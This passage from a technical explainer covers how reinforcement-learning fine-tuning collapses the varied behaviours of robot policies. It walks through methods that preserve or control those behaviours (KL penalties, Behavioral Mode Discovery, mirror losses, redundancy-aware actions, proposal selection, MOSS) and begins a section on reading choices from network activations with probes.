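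Sampling noise also narrows the options. If training uses batches of 16 attempts, a behaviour that the policy produces 1% of the time appears in only about 15% of batches, so training rarely reinforces it. In a small simulated example, Lochab and colleagues started a policy with equal probabilities for all the correct answers, but it still collapsed to one of them, determined by chance.

### A penalty for leaving the original policy

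Engineers can discourage large changes by subtracting a penalty from the reward. The usual penalty is β times the KL divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / original probability) over the new policy's behaviour. At the best compromise, moving a little probability from one way to another gains nothing. This requires

reward − β · log(new probability / original probability)

to be the same for every way, and solving for the new probability gives

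new probability ∝ original probability · exp(reward / β)

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the full derivation.

Suppose a policy does a task one way 60% of the time, with a success rate of 0.8, and a second way 40% of the time, with a success rate of 0.9. With β = 0.05, the exponents are 0.8 / 0.05 = 16 and 0.9 / 0.05 = 18, so the ratio of the second way to the first becomes (0.4 / 0.6) · e², or about 4.9. The second way's share rises from 40% to about 83%.

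| β | Second way's share, success rates 0.8 and 0.9 | Second way's share, equal success rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 83% | 40% |
| 0.01 | 99.99% | 40% |

In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) stress that when β is small, a small difference in reward produces a very large difference in probability. They also stress that when two behaviours earn equal rewards, no value of β makes the one that was rarer after imitation more likely relative to the other.

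Real algorithms may not reach this optimum, because training may stop early or the network may be unable to represent the ideal mixture. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that when the network can't represent the mixture, a small β pushes training towards the policy with the highest success rate, even if that policy keeps few ways of doing the task. Suppose a network can either keep the 60/40 split and succeed 95% of the time, or use only the first way and succeed 97% of the time. Dropping the second way lowers the score by β · log(1 / 0.6), or 0.51β, so the collapsed policy scores higher whenever β is below about 0.04.

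### Variety in actions and variety in movement

In *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies*, Longhini, Emukpere and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure variety and a way to protect it. They warn that variety in a robot's actions can be misleading. A policy that chose at random between the three-link arm's joint velocities (0, 0.4, 0.2) and (0, 0.5, 0) would vary its joint actions but always move the hand the same way. In general, the starting noise affects later states only through the actions, so the states can never contain more information about the noise than the actions do.

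Longhini and colleagues therefore measure variety in the states that the robot visits. The starting noise is a poor label for a way of doing a task, because the policy draws new noise for every chunk of actions, while the robot's way of doing the task lasts for a whole episode. They add a code, z, drawn once per episode from a small set of numbers. As in DSRL, a steering network chooses the frozen policy's starting noise, but it receives the code as well as the current state. A classifier, q, then estimates the code from the states.

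The measure is the mutual information between code and states, which is how much a state reveals about the code. They estimate it as the average of

log q(z | state) − log p(z)

where p(z) is the probability of drawing the code. With four equally likely codes, the average is 0 if the classifier can only guess and log 4, or about 1.39, if it is always certain and correct. The researchers tested the measure in a two-dimensional navigation task, using policies trained on demonstrations with one, two or four goals. The estimates were 0.00, 0.58 and 1.06, against theoretical maximums of 0, 0.69 and 1.39.

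The result depends on what the engineer includes in the state. If the state contains joint angles, two postures with the same hand position still count as different.

### Fine-tuning with a reward for variety

Behavioral Mode Discovery (BMD) has two stages. For the first 200 epochs, the steering network earns reward only for making the code recognisable, starting with short episodes and moving to longer ones. The second stage adds the task reward:

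total reward = task reward + λ · (log q(z | state) − log p(z))

With four codes, the bonus is 1.28λ when the classifier gives the correct code a probability of 90%, and −0.92λ when that probability is 10%. If the robot did the same thing for every code, the bonus would be at most zero. Longhini and colleagues delay the task reward because it could otherwise eliminate ways of doing the task before the steering network has found them.

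They compared three kinds of fine-tuning, with and without BMD. Direct fine-tuning (DPPO) changes the weights of the diffusion policy. Residual fine-tuning freezes the policy and learns a small correction to its actions. For steering, they used DSRL. There were five simulated robot tasks:

- In Reach, an arm touches a sphere after passing an obstacle on either side.
- In Lift, it stands a peg upright, gripping it from either of two sides.
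- In Avoid, it crosses a table of obstacles by any of 24 routes.
- In the walking task, a four-legged ANYmal robot goes to any of four goals.
- In Kitchen, an arm completes three of four subtasks in any of 24 orders.

The next table shows ordinary fine-tuning. Each cell gives the overall success rate, followed by the number of ways that succeeded at least 80% of the time. The fine-tuning results are averages over three training runs.

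| Task | Before | Direct | Residual | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach (2 ways) | 32%, 0 | 93%, 2 | 100%, 2 | 98%, 2 |
| Lift (2) | 14%, 0 | 99%, 1 | 100%, 1 | 78%, 0.7 |
| Avoid (24) | 94%, 20 | 100%, 6.3 | 98%, 1 | 100%, 2 |
| Walking (4) | 41%, 0 | 99%, 1.3 | 98%, 3.7 | 100%, 1 |
| Kitchen (24) | 0%, 0 | 56%, 0.7 | 100%, 1 | 99%, 1 |

The zeros before fine-tuning reflect low success, not a lack of variety. In Lift, for example, the original policy gripped the peg from both sides about equally often, but after direct or residual fine-tuning it nearly always used one side.

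In some of these collapses, the options were probably unequal to begin with. The routes in Avoid differ in length, and Longhini and colleagues suspect that the reward favoured the shorter ones. In Kitchen, every ordinary method chose the same order: kettle, burner, light switch. They would be unlikely to all choose the same one of 24 orders by chance, so the reward or the original policy probably favoured it.

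These are the results with BMD. The researchers combined it only with steering in the last two tasks.

| Task | Direct | Residual | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 98%, 2 | 99%, 2 | 100%, 2 |
| Lift | 99%, 1 | 99%, 2 | 88%, 1.7 |
| Avoid | 94%, 9.7 | 99%, 7.3 | 100%, 10 |
| Walking | – | – | 97%, 3.7 |
| Kitchen | – | – | 82%, 2.3 |

BMD preserved more ways of doing the task in most cases, but it did not preserve the second grip in Lift under direct fine-tuning, and at best it kept half of the original routes in Avoid. In Kitchen, it lowered the success rate from 99% to 82%. In the walking task, ordinary residual fine-tuning without BMD preserved as many goals as fine-tuning with it.

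In the navigation task, the choice of fine-tuning method mattered once Longhini and colleagues rotated the four goals away from their positions in the demonstrations. With residual fine-tuning, the robot still reached all four goals after a 22.5-degree rotation, but only two after 45 degrees. Adding BMD restored all four. With steering, BMD lessened the collapse but did not prevent it. After the smaller rotation, the average number of goals reached reliably rose only from 1 to 1.3, and average success fell from 100% to 33%. After the larger rotation, the robot spread its attempts over more goals, but average success stayed at 33%. The researchers conclude that the original policy itself needs further fine-tuning in this case.

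When the researchers encouraged general exploration in the walking task by adding a bonus for randomness or novelty to ordinary steering, the robot still ended up with a single goal.

### What the method depends on

Longhini and colleagues tested BMD with parts removed on the Lift task, using residual fine-tuning. The success rate averaged over the two grips fell from 99% to 79% without the discovery stage and to 83% without the gradual increase in episode length. It fell to zero when the steering network and classifier were no longer updated during fine-tuning. As the policy changes, the robot reaches states that were not in the old classifier's training data, so the classifier's predictions no longer provide a useful bonus.

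The weight λ also needs tuning, because a large bonus can outweigh the task reward and lower success. The number of codes needs tuning too. In the navigation task with the larger rotation, four codes were too few for residual fine-tuning to find all four goals, because the classifier sometimes treated small variations in the path to one goal as separate behaviours. Eight codes were enough. With direct fine-tuning, however, going from four codes to eight lowered success from 100% to 64%.

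The policy does not always need the steering network afterwards. When the researchers removed it in Lift and went back to random starting noise, the policy with residual corrections still used both grips and averaged 94% success across them, so the corrections had evidently learned to support both.

### Collapse in other studies

Simsir and Oguz (2026), in *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering*, also found that a policy trained with ordinary DSRL reached only one of four equally good goals, while a directly fine-tuned policy still reached some of them. Their method adds a learned shift to each draw of starting noise and limits the shift's average squared size. With limits of 0.01 and 0.05, the policy still reached several goals, but with 0.1 it reached only one.

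In the corridor, an average squared shift of only 0.2 in the noise can carry every leftward draw just past the boundary at −0.52, after which the robot never goes left. On four standard tasks, Simsir and Oguz found that limits above 0.1 on this shift generally gave strong performance, so an engineer who tunes only for reward may choose a limit that allows collapse. Their evidence on goals and routes comes from plotted paths, not from counts of how often the robot chose each one.

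They also measured how varied the actions were while a simulated hand learned to reorient a pen. Steering reduced this variety, while direct fine-tuning left it close to its original level. In the four-goal task, however, direct fine-tuning had caused the controller to stop reaching some of the goals. The tasks differ, but the results fit the warning that varied actions do not guarantee varied behaviour.

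The evidence for a large vision-language-action model is less specific. *ExToken* (2026) reports that videos of OpenVLA-OFT's attempts became steadily more alike during reinforcement learning, while its success rate levelled off early. The similarity score does not distinguish between losing ways to succeed and losing ways to fail, and the model had started from a single demonstration.

Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026) report an exception in *OGPO*. Their method fine-tunes the whole policy with a critic that estimates future reward. In an example with two nearly equal modes, the policy kept both even after training converged. The remaining variation in its actions lay at right angles to the direction in which the critic's estimate rose fastest. Such variation has little effect on estimated reward, much as null-space motion leaves the hand where it is, so training does little to remove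 it. They also describe a common reward of −1 for every step until the task is complete. Under that reward, a 100-step route earns −100 and a 110-step route earns −110, so the two routes earn different rewards even if both always succeed.

Fine-tuning can only remove variety that imitation has preserved. Zhang and colleagues' Push-T policies nearly always pushed in one direction before any reinforcement learning.

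### Is variety worth keeping?

The main argument for keeping several ways to do a task is that they give the robot a fallback. Lochab and colleagues prove that when some ways stop working and it isn't known in advance which, a policy that uses all of them equally has the highest worst-case success rate. If one of three ways is blocked, this policy still succeeds two thirds of the time, while a policy with a 60/30/10 split may succeed only 40% of the time and one that uses a single way may always fail.

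The proof assumes that the policy keeps choosing as before. A robot that can retry doesn't need to choose as evenly between the two ways. If its usual way is blocked and it chooses the other way 40% of the time, it has a 92% chance of trying that way at least once in five independent attempts. At 2%, the chance is about 10%.

There is little direct evidence from robots that variety helps. Longhini and colleagues did not block a preferred behaviour after training. Their closest test was to lock one leg joint of the walking robot, but they appear to have trained the policies with the fault present. Ordinary steering succeeded 98% of the time but reached only one of the four goals. BMD succeeded 69% of the time, reaching two goals reliably and almost always failing at one. When there is time to retrain after a fault, one reliable behaviour may be better than several that vary in reliability.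 The truck-unloading robot is better evidence for variety, because it could compare several grasps in a simulator before acting.

Keeping several ways of doing a task also has drawbacks. BMD needs a discovery stage and two extra networks, and too large a bonus slows learning. Engineers have to test every way the robot might use, and people working nearby may find it harder to anticipate a robot that changes sides from one attempt to the next.

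An engineer can make the robot more predictable by holding the code constant, which keeps the alternatives available without choosing among them at random. But the codes need new labels after every training run, because a code's goal can change between runs. Longhini and colleagues compared three runs of the walking task in pairs, and in two of the three pairs, no code led mainly to the same goal in both runs.

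## Constraining the choice by design

A code whose meaning changes with every training run is of little use to an engineer who needs the robot to pass the post on the left both before and after an update. Designers can control more of the choice by changing the training loss, the form of the policy's output or the actions the robot executes, or by adding a separate selector, though each method determines only part of the behaviour.

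### Mirrored situations, mirrored actions

A designer can require a policy to treat left and right alike. Let M be the operation that swaps left and right in a state or an action. The mirror loss is

mirror loss = sum of ‖π(s) − M(π(M(s)))‖²

where π(s) is the policy's action in state s and the sum runs over the states in a training batch. For each state, the algorithm computes the policy's action in the mirrored state, mirrors that action back and compares it with the action in the original state. Suppose the robot in the corridor is slightly to the right of the post and steers at +0.8. If it steers at −0.3 from the mirrored position, the mirrored-back action is +0.3 and the loss is 0.5², or 0.25. The loss is zero if it steers at −0.8 there.

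In *Learning Symmetric and Low-Energy Locomotion*, Yu, Turk and Liu (2018) used this loss to train simulated walkers and runners. They multiplied it by 4 and added it to PPO's loss rather than to the reward, because policy gradient methods assume that changing the weights changes how likely an action is, not how much reward it earns. They compared actions because comparing strides would require a complete gait cycle, which an untrained policy may never produce.

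The asymmetry measure was the difference between the two legs' average joint torques, divided by the mean of those averages. Legs with average torques of 5 and 3 would score 0.5.

| Simulated task | Asymmetry without the mirror loss | Asymmetry with the mirror loss |
|---|---|---|
| Two-legged walk | 0.113 | 0.015 |
| Two-legged run | 0.498 | 0.003 |
| Humanoid walk | 0.069 | 0.008 |
| Humanoid run | 0.039 | 0.014 |

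The mirror loss also lowered torque in all four tasks, by 8% to 33%. All these policies trained with temporary forces that held the body upright and pushed it forward. Without these forces, most policies fell or stood still, whether or not they used the mirror loss.

The loss did not determine the gait. At 7 m/s, a four-legged character learned to trot or gallop depending on the random seed. The loss also allowed asymmetric movement in asymmetric situations. A humanoid carrying 10 kilograms in its right hand moved more vigorously on its left side to compensate.

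A deterministic policy that satisfied the mirror condition exactly would be unable to choose a side in a perfectly symmetric state. In such a state M(s) equals s, so the condition becomes

π(s) = M(π(s))

and the action must be its own mirror image. For a robot in the middle of the corridor, that means a steering action equal to its own negative, which can only be 0, and the robot drives into the post. A two-armed robot facing a cup in the centre would have to reach with both hands or neither.

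Real sensor readings are rarely perfectly symmetric, but a robot one millimetre off centre may still steer only slightly to one side, and sensor noise may determine which side.

Randomness can break the tie without making the policy favour a side overall. Yu and colleagues applied the loss only to the policy's mean action, so exploration could still push the body either way. A flow policy can also be symmetric overall while its starting noise determines the side, but the designer wanted to avoid a random choice.

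### Symmetry as a description of a gait

More recent work uses symmetry to specify the gait, which the mirror loss does not determine. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Dynamic Quadrupedal Gaits*, trained one policy to trot, bound, half-bound and gallop on command. Each leg has a phase offset, a number that sets when the leg begins its cycle within the stride. In a trot, one diagonal pair has an offset of 0 and the other 0.5. In a bound, the hind legs have an offset of 0 and the front legs 0.5.

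The reward penalises a foot that moves when it should be on the ground, or presses on the ground when it should be in the air. It also penalises legs that have the same offset but different joint angles:

penalty = 0.15 · (1 − exp(−5d))

where d is the total difference in their joint angles. A total difference of 0.1 radians costs 0.059. During a gallop all four offsets differ, so this term has no effect. When the robot walks backward, the method runs the leg cycles in reverse.

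In simulation at 0.5 m/s, the full policy's cost of transport was 1.10, compared with 1.39 for a policy trained without the joint-angle penalty and 1.25 for one trained without the reversal. The three policies used similar amounts of energy when moving backward. The joint-angle penalty also roughly halved the error in following the commanded gait, from 0.4 to 0.2, but that error includes the joint-angle differences that the penalty discourages. The energy saving is therefore better evidence that the penalty helps.

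On a real Unitree Go2 moving at 0.8 m/s, the footfalls of the trot and gallop closely matched the commanded timing, while those of the bound and half-bound were off by about 0.1 seconds. The robot stayed stable in all four gaits.

This approach fixes the order of the footfalls and leaves the detailed joint movements to training. The designer must also supply formulas for how stride time and ground contact vary with speed. The user must choose the gait, including which front leg leads in a half-bound, so the robot never has to choose between equivalent left-leading and right-leading versions.

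### Commanding the spare joint

Neither kind of symmetry determines where a seven-joint arm puts its elbow. If a policy outputs only the hand's pose (position and orientation), a lower-level controller positions the elbow. A policy that outputs all seven joint angles has to learn how the joints together move the hand.

*Redundancy-aware Action Spaces for Robot Learning* (Mazzaglia, Backshall and colleagues, 2024) combines hand-pose and joint control by having the policy output the hand's pose and one more number for the spare joint. In one version, this number is the elbow's angle around the line from shoulder to wrist. In the other, ERJ, it is the base joint's angle, which the controller sets before solving for the other six joints.

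The three-link arm shows what remains undecided. Suppose the policy commands its hand to be at (1, 2) and also commands the base joint.

| Base joint | End of the first link | Distance from there to the hand | Possible postures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | (1, 0) | 2.00 | One, with the other two links in a straight line |
| 90° | (0, 1) | 1.41 | Two, with the second link ending at (1, 1) or (0, 2) |
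| 180° | (−1, 0) | 2.83 | None, because the other two links reach only 2 units |

Fixing the spare joint removes the continuous range of postures, but the solver may still have to choose between two. The policy can also issue impossible commands. In Mazzaglia and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiments, such commands stopped the robot and earned no reward.

The tests of ERJ on a real Franka arm used policies trained by imitation on 32 demonstrations per task. Each success rate comes from ten trials.

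| Task | Hand pose only | All seven joints | ERJ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a cup inside a cabinet | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Remove the cup, starting inside | 40% | 90% | 80% |
| Reach and remove the cup | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| Retrieve a toy bear from clutter | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Press a button with the elbow | 0% | 100% | 100% |

ERJ was far better than hand-pose control, but no better than controlling all seven joints. In simulated reinforcement learning, however, ERJ performed much better overall than either alternative after 500,000 steps on six tasks where the whole arm's posture mattered. On eight ordinary simulated tasks, it learned as fast as hand-pose control and faster than joint control.

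The elbow-angle version did best on simple tasks that needed an exact arm posture, but learned more slowly on other tasks, probably because more of its commands were impossible. Commanding the base joint worked best overall by a wide margin, while performance collapsed when any of the even-numbered joints was commanded. ERJ took 19 milliseconds per step, compared with 12 for hand-pose control. The arm can also still reach singularities, postures in which the joints cannot move the hand in some direction.

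ERJ lets the policy control the elbow through one number, but it does not choose an elbow position for the designer. An engineer can monitor or override that number without changing the commanded hand pose.

### Shifting an action without changing its reward

A designer who prefers a particular posture can act on that preference more directly. In *Redundancy Resolution as Action Bias in Policy Search for Robotic Manipulation*, Al-Hafez and Steil (2022) shift the actions the robot executes during training towards a secondary goal without changing the immediate reward. They apply the idea of null-space control to the reward instead of the arm's geometry.

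Suppose the reward for the three-link arm depends only on how the hand moves, and the designer wants the joints to move slowly. The policy outputs joint velocities of (0, 0, 1). Adding 0.4 times the null direction, (0, 1, −2), gives (0, 0.4, 0.2). The hand's motion and the reward stay the same, but the size of the joint velocity falls from 1.00 to 0.45.

A penalty on joint speed in the reward would also favour the second motion. But the policy could reduce that penalty further by moving the hand too slowly, just as robots with a large energy penalty stood still. Shifting only among actions with equal reward removes that immediate trade-off and leaves no penalty weight to balance against the task.

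Al-Hafez and Steil used the method to train a seven-joint Franka arm to reach a target and to pick up an object. They tried it with TD3, a reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from stored experience, and with an evolution strategy, which tests random changes to the weights and moves towards those that earn more reward. They tested the trained policies in simulation and on the real arm. They report that the policies were safer to run on the robot, and that the method interfered little with the main task and needed no significant tuning. Their evidence is more qualitative than that for the other methods.

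Equal immediate rewards do not guarantee equal rewards later. Moving the joints more slowly may leave the arm in a posture that makes the next part of the reach harder. The method also requires actions that earn equal immediate rewards. If the reward already penalises joint speed, (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0.4, 0.2) earn different rewards, so the designer has to keep the secondary goal out of the reward.

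### Several proposals and a score

The designer can also let the policy generate several actions and add a rule for choosing one. In *Coordinated Humanoid Manipulation with Choice Policies*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to output five action sequences at once. Training moves only the sequence closest to the demonstrated one towards it, so different outputs can specialise. A second part of the network predicts each sequence's error, measured as its squared distance from the demonstration, and the robot executes the sequence with the lowest predicted error.

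In the corridor, where 70% of demonstrators pass on the right, two proposals could settle at +1 and −1. Their expected squared errors would be 1.2 and 2.8, so the robot would always go right. But a third proposal that is never the closest to a demonstration could stay at 0.1. Its expected error would be only 0.93, so the robot would select it and hit the post. Squared error favours compromises both when it scores proposals and when it trains a regression policy. In a real network the proposals share layers, so an unused one might not stay in place.

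Qi and colleagues tested the method on a humanoid that had to pick up a plate, pass it to its other hand and insert it in a dishwasher rack. They also used the same five proposals without the scores. Each row shows the number of successes in ten trials.

| Method | Pickup | Handover | Insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal with the lowest predicted error | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| Random proposal | 10 | 6 | 3 |
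| Average of the five | 9 | 4 | 0 |
| Best single proposal throughout | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Worst single proposal throughout | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Diffusion policy | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| Behaviour cloning with one action sequence | 9 | 7 | 5 |

Cowling estimates that two ten-trial scores must differ by about six successes to show a clear improvement. Scoring improved insertion by that much only over averaging and over using a single proposal. Its lead over diffusion and ordinary behaviour cloning could easily be due to chance.

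It is also doubtful that the proposals represented different ways of doing the task. In a run that Qi and colleagues plotted, the robot used one proposal for reaching and the handover, and another for grasping. The network seems to have divided the task into stages, which would explain why the robot failed when it used a single proposal throughout. The designer sets the number of proposals and the scoring rule, but cannot tell this robot to use a particular grip.

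### Choosing the most typical action

*Multimodal Action Diffusion for Robust End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Rodríguez-Vidal, Porres and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to select an action without training a scorer. A diffusion policy generates several combinations of throttle, steering and brake, each from different starting noise. The car executes the combination with the smallest average distance to the others.

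Suppose five draws in the corridor are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, −0.9 and −1.0. Their mean is 0.22, which would send the robot into the post. The most typical draw is 0.9, because it has the smallest average distance from the others (1.0), and it takes the robot safely past the post on the right.

On a simulated driving benchmark, a policy that computed one action without diffusion earned a driving score of 67.45. A similar policy with diffusion scored 70.14 when it always executed the first candidate and 77.90 when it chose the most typical one, so selection raised the score more than the change to diffusion did.

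The rule may help partly by making successive decisions agree. If each draw goes to the right 70% of the time, the majority of five draws goes to the right about 84% of the time. The chance that five successive decisions all choose the same side then rises from 17% to 41%. However, the rule suppresses the less common option even when it is better. It can also choose a bad compromise, as when the candidates are 1, 1, 0, −1 and −1 and it picks the stray 0 as the most typical.

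In the driving comparison, selection improved on an arbitrary candidate by 7.76 points, but this figure doesn't measure how far the chosen candidate fell short of the best one. Suppose three candidates each have an independent 60% chance of success. A perfect selector would succeed 94% of the time, so one that succeeds 80% of the time leaves a gap of 14 percentage points. Measuring this gap requires running every candidate from the same state. The dishwasher and driving comparisons did not do this, so they don't show how much a better selector could gain.

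### Choosing a strategy before an action

A selector can also choose a strategy first and then leave the details to the policy. Xiang, Lu and Bar-Shalom (2026), in *Diffusion Policy with Bayesian Expert Selection for Active Multi-Target Tracking*, did this for a simulated robot that has to find and follow several moving targets with a limited field of view. It has three strategies: explore, return to a target whose position has become uncertain, or follow a target for a fixed time after finding it. For each strategy, a model predicts the tracking reward and how uncertain that prediction is. The selector uses

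score = predicted reward − λ · uncertainty

and a diffusion policy generates movements for the strategy with the highest score. If one strategy has a predicted reward of 10 with an uncertainty of 3, and another has 9 with an uncertainty of 1, the second wins when λ is 1. The model learns from recorded data and does not update while the robot runs, so caution guards against predictions for situations that the data barely cover.

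| How the robot chose its strategy | Average position error |
|---|---|
| Left to the diffusion policy's random noise | 521.6 |
| Drawn at random from the three | 524.3 |
| The best single strategy throughout | 512.2 |
| Highest predicted reward (λ = 0) | 500.3 |
| Highest cautious score (λ = 1) | 480.8 |

The order fits the argument for caution, but each average comes from only five episodes, and the largest difference between averages is about 44, while the standard deviation was above 100 in every row. Xiang and colleagues used the same seeds for every method, so comparing the methods episode by episode might show clearer differences than these averages do.

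### A separate noise region for each mode

None of these selectors lets a person ask for a particular behaviour mode. Ma and colleagues designed MOSS for this purpose. In their test with four routes, the noise regions of an ordinary flow policy overlapped too much for reliable control, so MOSS creates separate regions during training:

1. Each demonstration has a label for its mode, such as left or right.
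2. At moments where the modes diverge, the method averages the next actions for each mode and subtracts the average across modes.
3. The result sets the direction in which to move the centre of that mode's starting noise.

In the corridor, the mode averages are +1 and −1 and their average is 0, so the two centres lie on opposite sides of zero. That average weights each mode equally, so the 70/30 split in the demonstrations does not shift the centres.

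A small network estimates how much the modes differ at each moment. Where they differ a lot, the method moves the centres of their noise distributions apart and can narrow each distribution. If the midpoint between two centres is three standard deviations from each, only about 0.1% of draws fall on the other mode's side. Where the modes require similar movements, their noise overlaps and the policy can learn from all the demonstrations together. The flow network receives only the noise, not the mode label.

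On a real robot, Ma and colleagues compared MOSS with a flow policy that received the requested mode as an ordinary input. The middle columns show how often the robot used each of two modes when that mode was requested.

| Task | Followed request, ordinary input | Followed request, MOSS | Success, ordinary input | Success, MOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place cups | 15%, 85% | 95%, 100% | 70% | 98% |
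| Pick vegetables | 0%, 60% | 80%, 65% | 65% | 75% |
| Open a drawer | 85%, 0% | 90%, 75% | 85% | 83% |

A policy that receives the mode as an input can learn to predict the demonstrated action from the scene and ignore the label, much as the humanoid relied on its pose instead of the apple. The difference between this method and MOSS was smaller in simulation, where the mode input often worked well. When placing a wine bottle, it beat MOSS 94% to 86% on one mode and tied on the other.

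MOSS also followed more than 90% of requests for a mode that appeared in only 10 of 100 demonstrations. In a cube-pushing task, the full method, which adjusts the separation from moment to moment, followed 99% and 100% of requests, compared with 86% and 85% when the researchers held the separation fixed.

MOSS needs labelled demonstrations and a fixed list of modes before training begins, so it cannot offer a continuous range of elbow heights, for example. A person or another program has to judge which mode is best.

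### Reaching around a post

Suppose a seven-joint arm has to reach a cup directly in front of it, with a post halfway between them. The hand can pass the post on either side, and the elbow can take a range of positions for each hand position.

| Method | Side of the post | Elbow | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror loss | Equal treatment of both sides, but no choice from the exact centre | Mirrored between sides, otherwise free | Something else has to break the tie |
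| Hand pose plus base joint | Learned from reward or demonstrations | Commanded by the policy | Impossible commands and a dependence on which joint is commanded |
| Biased actions | Learned from reward | Shifted towards the designer's goal where rewards tie | The shift can make later movements harder |
| Scored proposals | Chosen by the score | Included in the chosen proposal | The score can favour the wrong proposal |
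| MOSS | Chosen by the user | Learned from demonstrations of that mode | Labelled demonstrations and a fixed list of modes |

If the main danger is the elbow hitting the post, commanding the base joint lets the policy avoid the collision, provided the reward or the demonstrations teach it to. Biased actions can keep the elbow clear even if the reward measures only the hand's progress. Neither method specifies which side of the post the hand takes. If people are standing on the right and the arm must pass on the left, MOSS is the most direct option, but the demonstrations must include successful reaches on the left.

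The methods could also be combined. MOSS could set the side while an extra output controls the elbow, and a mirror loss could help the policy learn both sides equally well. When the post is exactly in the centre, however, mirroring the scene changes nothing, so a mirror loss that used the same leftward noise for both actions would push the policy towards steering straight at the post. The algorithm would have to mirror the noise too, so that the loss compares a request for the left with a request for the right.

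## Finding the choice inside the network

Most policies have no separate noise regions or extra outputs through which an engineer could set their choices. An engineer who wants to find out which hand such a policy is about to use, or make it use the other one, has to work with its activations, the numbers its layers compute from each observation. The findings are more useful if they also hold for other policies that behave the same way.

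### Do networks that behave alike work alike?

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, used 3,400 networks to study solution degeneracy, the variation among networks that do the same task equally well. Each network learned one of four tasks: remembering the last signal on each of several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, producing a sine wave of a requested frequency, or tracking a position from speed and direction. For each version of a task, they trained 50 networks from different initial weights and stopped them at about the same training error.

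They measured how much the networks differed at three levels:

- **Behaviour:** the standard deviation of the networks' errors when the trial, or the delay between pulses, was twice as long as in training.
- **Dynamics:** how differently the networks' activity changes over time. For each network, they fitted a matrix that predicts the next activity from earlier activity. They then rotated or reflected one network's matrix to match another's as closely as possible and measured the remaining difference.
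- **Weights:** the difference between two networks' recurrent weights after reordering the units to match as closely as possible.

They then varied four factors, including the strength of feature learning, which is how much training changes a network's internal activity instead of relying on the random features it started with.

| Change | Dynamics | Weights | Behaviour on longer trials |
|---|---|---|---|
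| Harder task | More alike | Less alike | More alike |
| Stronger feature learning | More alike | Less alike | Less alike |
| Larger network | More alike | More alike | More alike |
| Penalty that favours simpler weights | More alike | More alike | More alike |

Harder tasks probably make the dynamics more alike because fewer patterns of activity can solve them. They also make the weights move further from their random starting values, which may explain why the weights end up further apart. Huang and colleagues found that dynamics became more alike and weights further apart when they added channels to any of the four tasks, and when they lengthened the delay or required a second output in the pulse task.

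Huang and colleagues obtained their result for larger networks while holding the strength of feature learning constant as they added units. In ordinary training, larger networks tend to learn features less strongly, which can make their dynamics less alike.

The weight measure may also exaggerate some differences. Suppose that in one network, unit 2 drives unit 1 with a weight of 1, and in another, unit 1 drives unit 2 with a weight of 1. Reordering the units makes these networks identical, so their distance is 0. But the units in this study apply the function tanh, and tanh(−x) = −tanh(x). Reversing the sign of everything that enters and leaves a unit therefore doesn't change the network's output. If the connection in the second network is −1 for this reason, the measured distance is 1.41, even though the two networks compute the same thing. (The rescaling that leaves ReLU networks unchanged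 does not work with tanh.)

Nobody has shown that these results apply to robots. The tasks mainly tested memory and decisions, and a network's output never changed what it observed next. The behaviour measure would also miss a difference in strategy. A policy that always passes a post on the left would count as identical to one that always passes it on the right if their errors were equal. Huang and colleagues leave tasks with several distinct solutions to future work.

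Jung and Park's hand study gives some reason to expect differences between robot policies, because the same joint angles did not have the same effect on every policy. An engineer who finds how one policy makes a choice should therefore check the next policy separately.

### Reading a choice with a probe

The simplest tool for reading activations is a linear probe, which *Progress Probes P^2* (2026) describes as a linear map from a network's activations to a quantity of interest. An engineer runs the policy, records the activations of one layer, labels each recording (with the hand the robot went on to use, for example) and fits

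prediction = w · activation + b

The policy itself does not change. If the probe predicts the label on new recordings, that layer contains information about the choice.

However, a probe can predict the choice from information that the network does not use. Suppose a policy for the corridor has two hidden units. Both are +1 when the robot is about to pass the post on the right and −1 when it is about to pass on the left, but only the first affects the steering. A probe can predict the side perfectly from either unit or from their average.

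To test whether a probe has found something the policy uses, an engineer can change the activation until the probe predicts the other side. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the smallest change that does this:

change = (wanted prediction − current prediction) · w / ‖w‖²

The next table applies the formula to a robot that is about to go right, with an activation of (1, 1). The wanted prediction is −1.

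| What the probe reads | w | Activation after the change | Side the robot takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First unit | (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | Left |
| Second unit | (0, 1) | (1, −1) | Right |
| Average of both | (0.5, 0.5) | (−1, −1) | Left |

After the change, all three probes predict left. In the second case the robot still goes right, because the probe reads a unit that doesn't affect the steering.

A similar gap appears in real policies. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) gave five vision-language-action models various kinds of instruction, including correct, empty and negated ones. A linear probe on each model's late layers classified the kind of instruction with over 99% accuracy. Yet one of the models, OpenVLA-OFT, used the instruction mainly when the scene left the goal open. On simulated tasks where the scene made the goal obvious, it succeeded in 100% of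 trials with the correct instruction and 96% with an empty one. On tasks where the same scene allowed several goals, removing the instruction lowered its success from 98% to 12%.

A probe can also detect something that is only correlated with the choice. In Jung and Park's first demonstrations, the robot's starting pose was correlated with which side the apple was on. If the choice of hand also varied with the pose, a probe trained on such data to predict the hand could succeed by detecting the pose, even if the policy had not yet selected a hand.

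### Finding the features that carry a choice

A probe finds only what its labels describe, and single units are hard to interpret because each one often mixes several quantities. A sparse autoencoder addresses both problems. It is a second network that learns, without labels, to rebuild each activation from a few directions out of a large set:

activation ≈ b + α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + …

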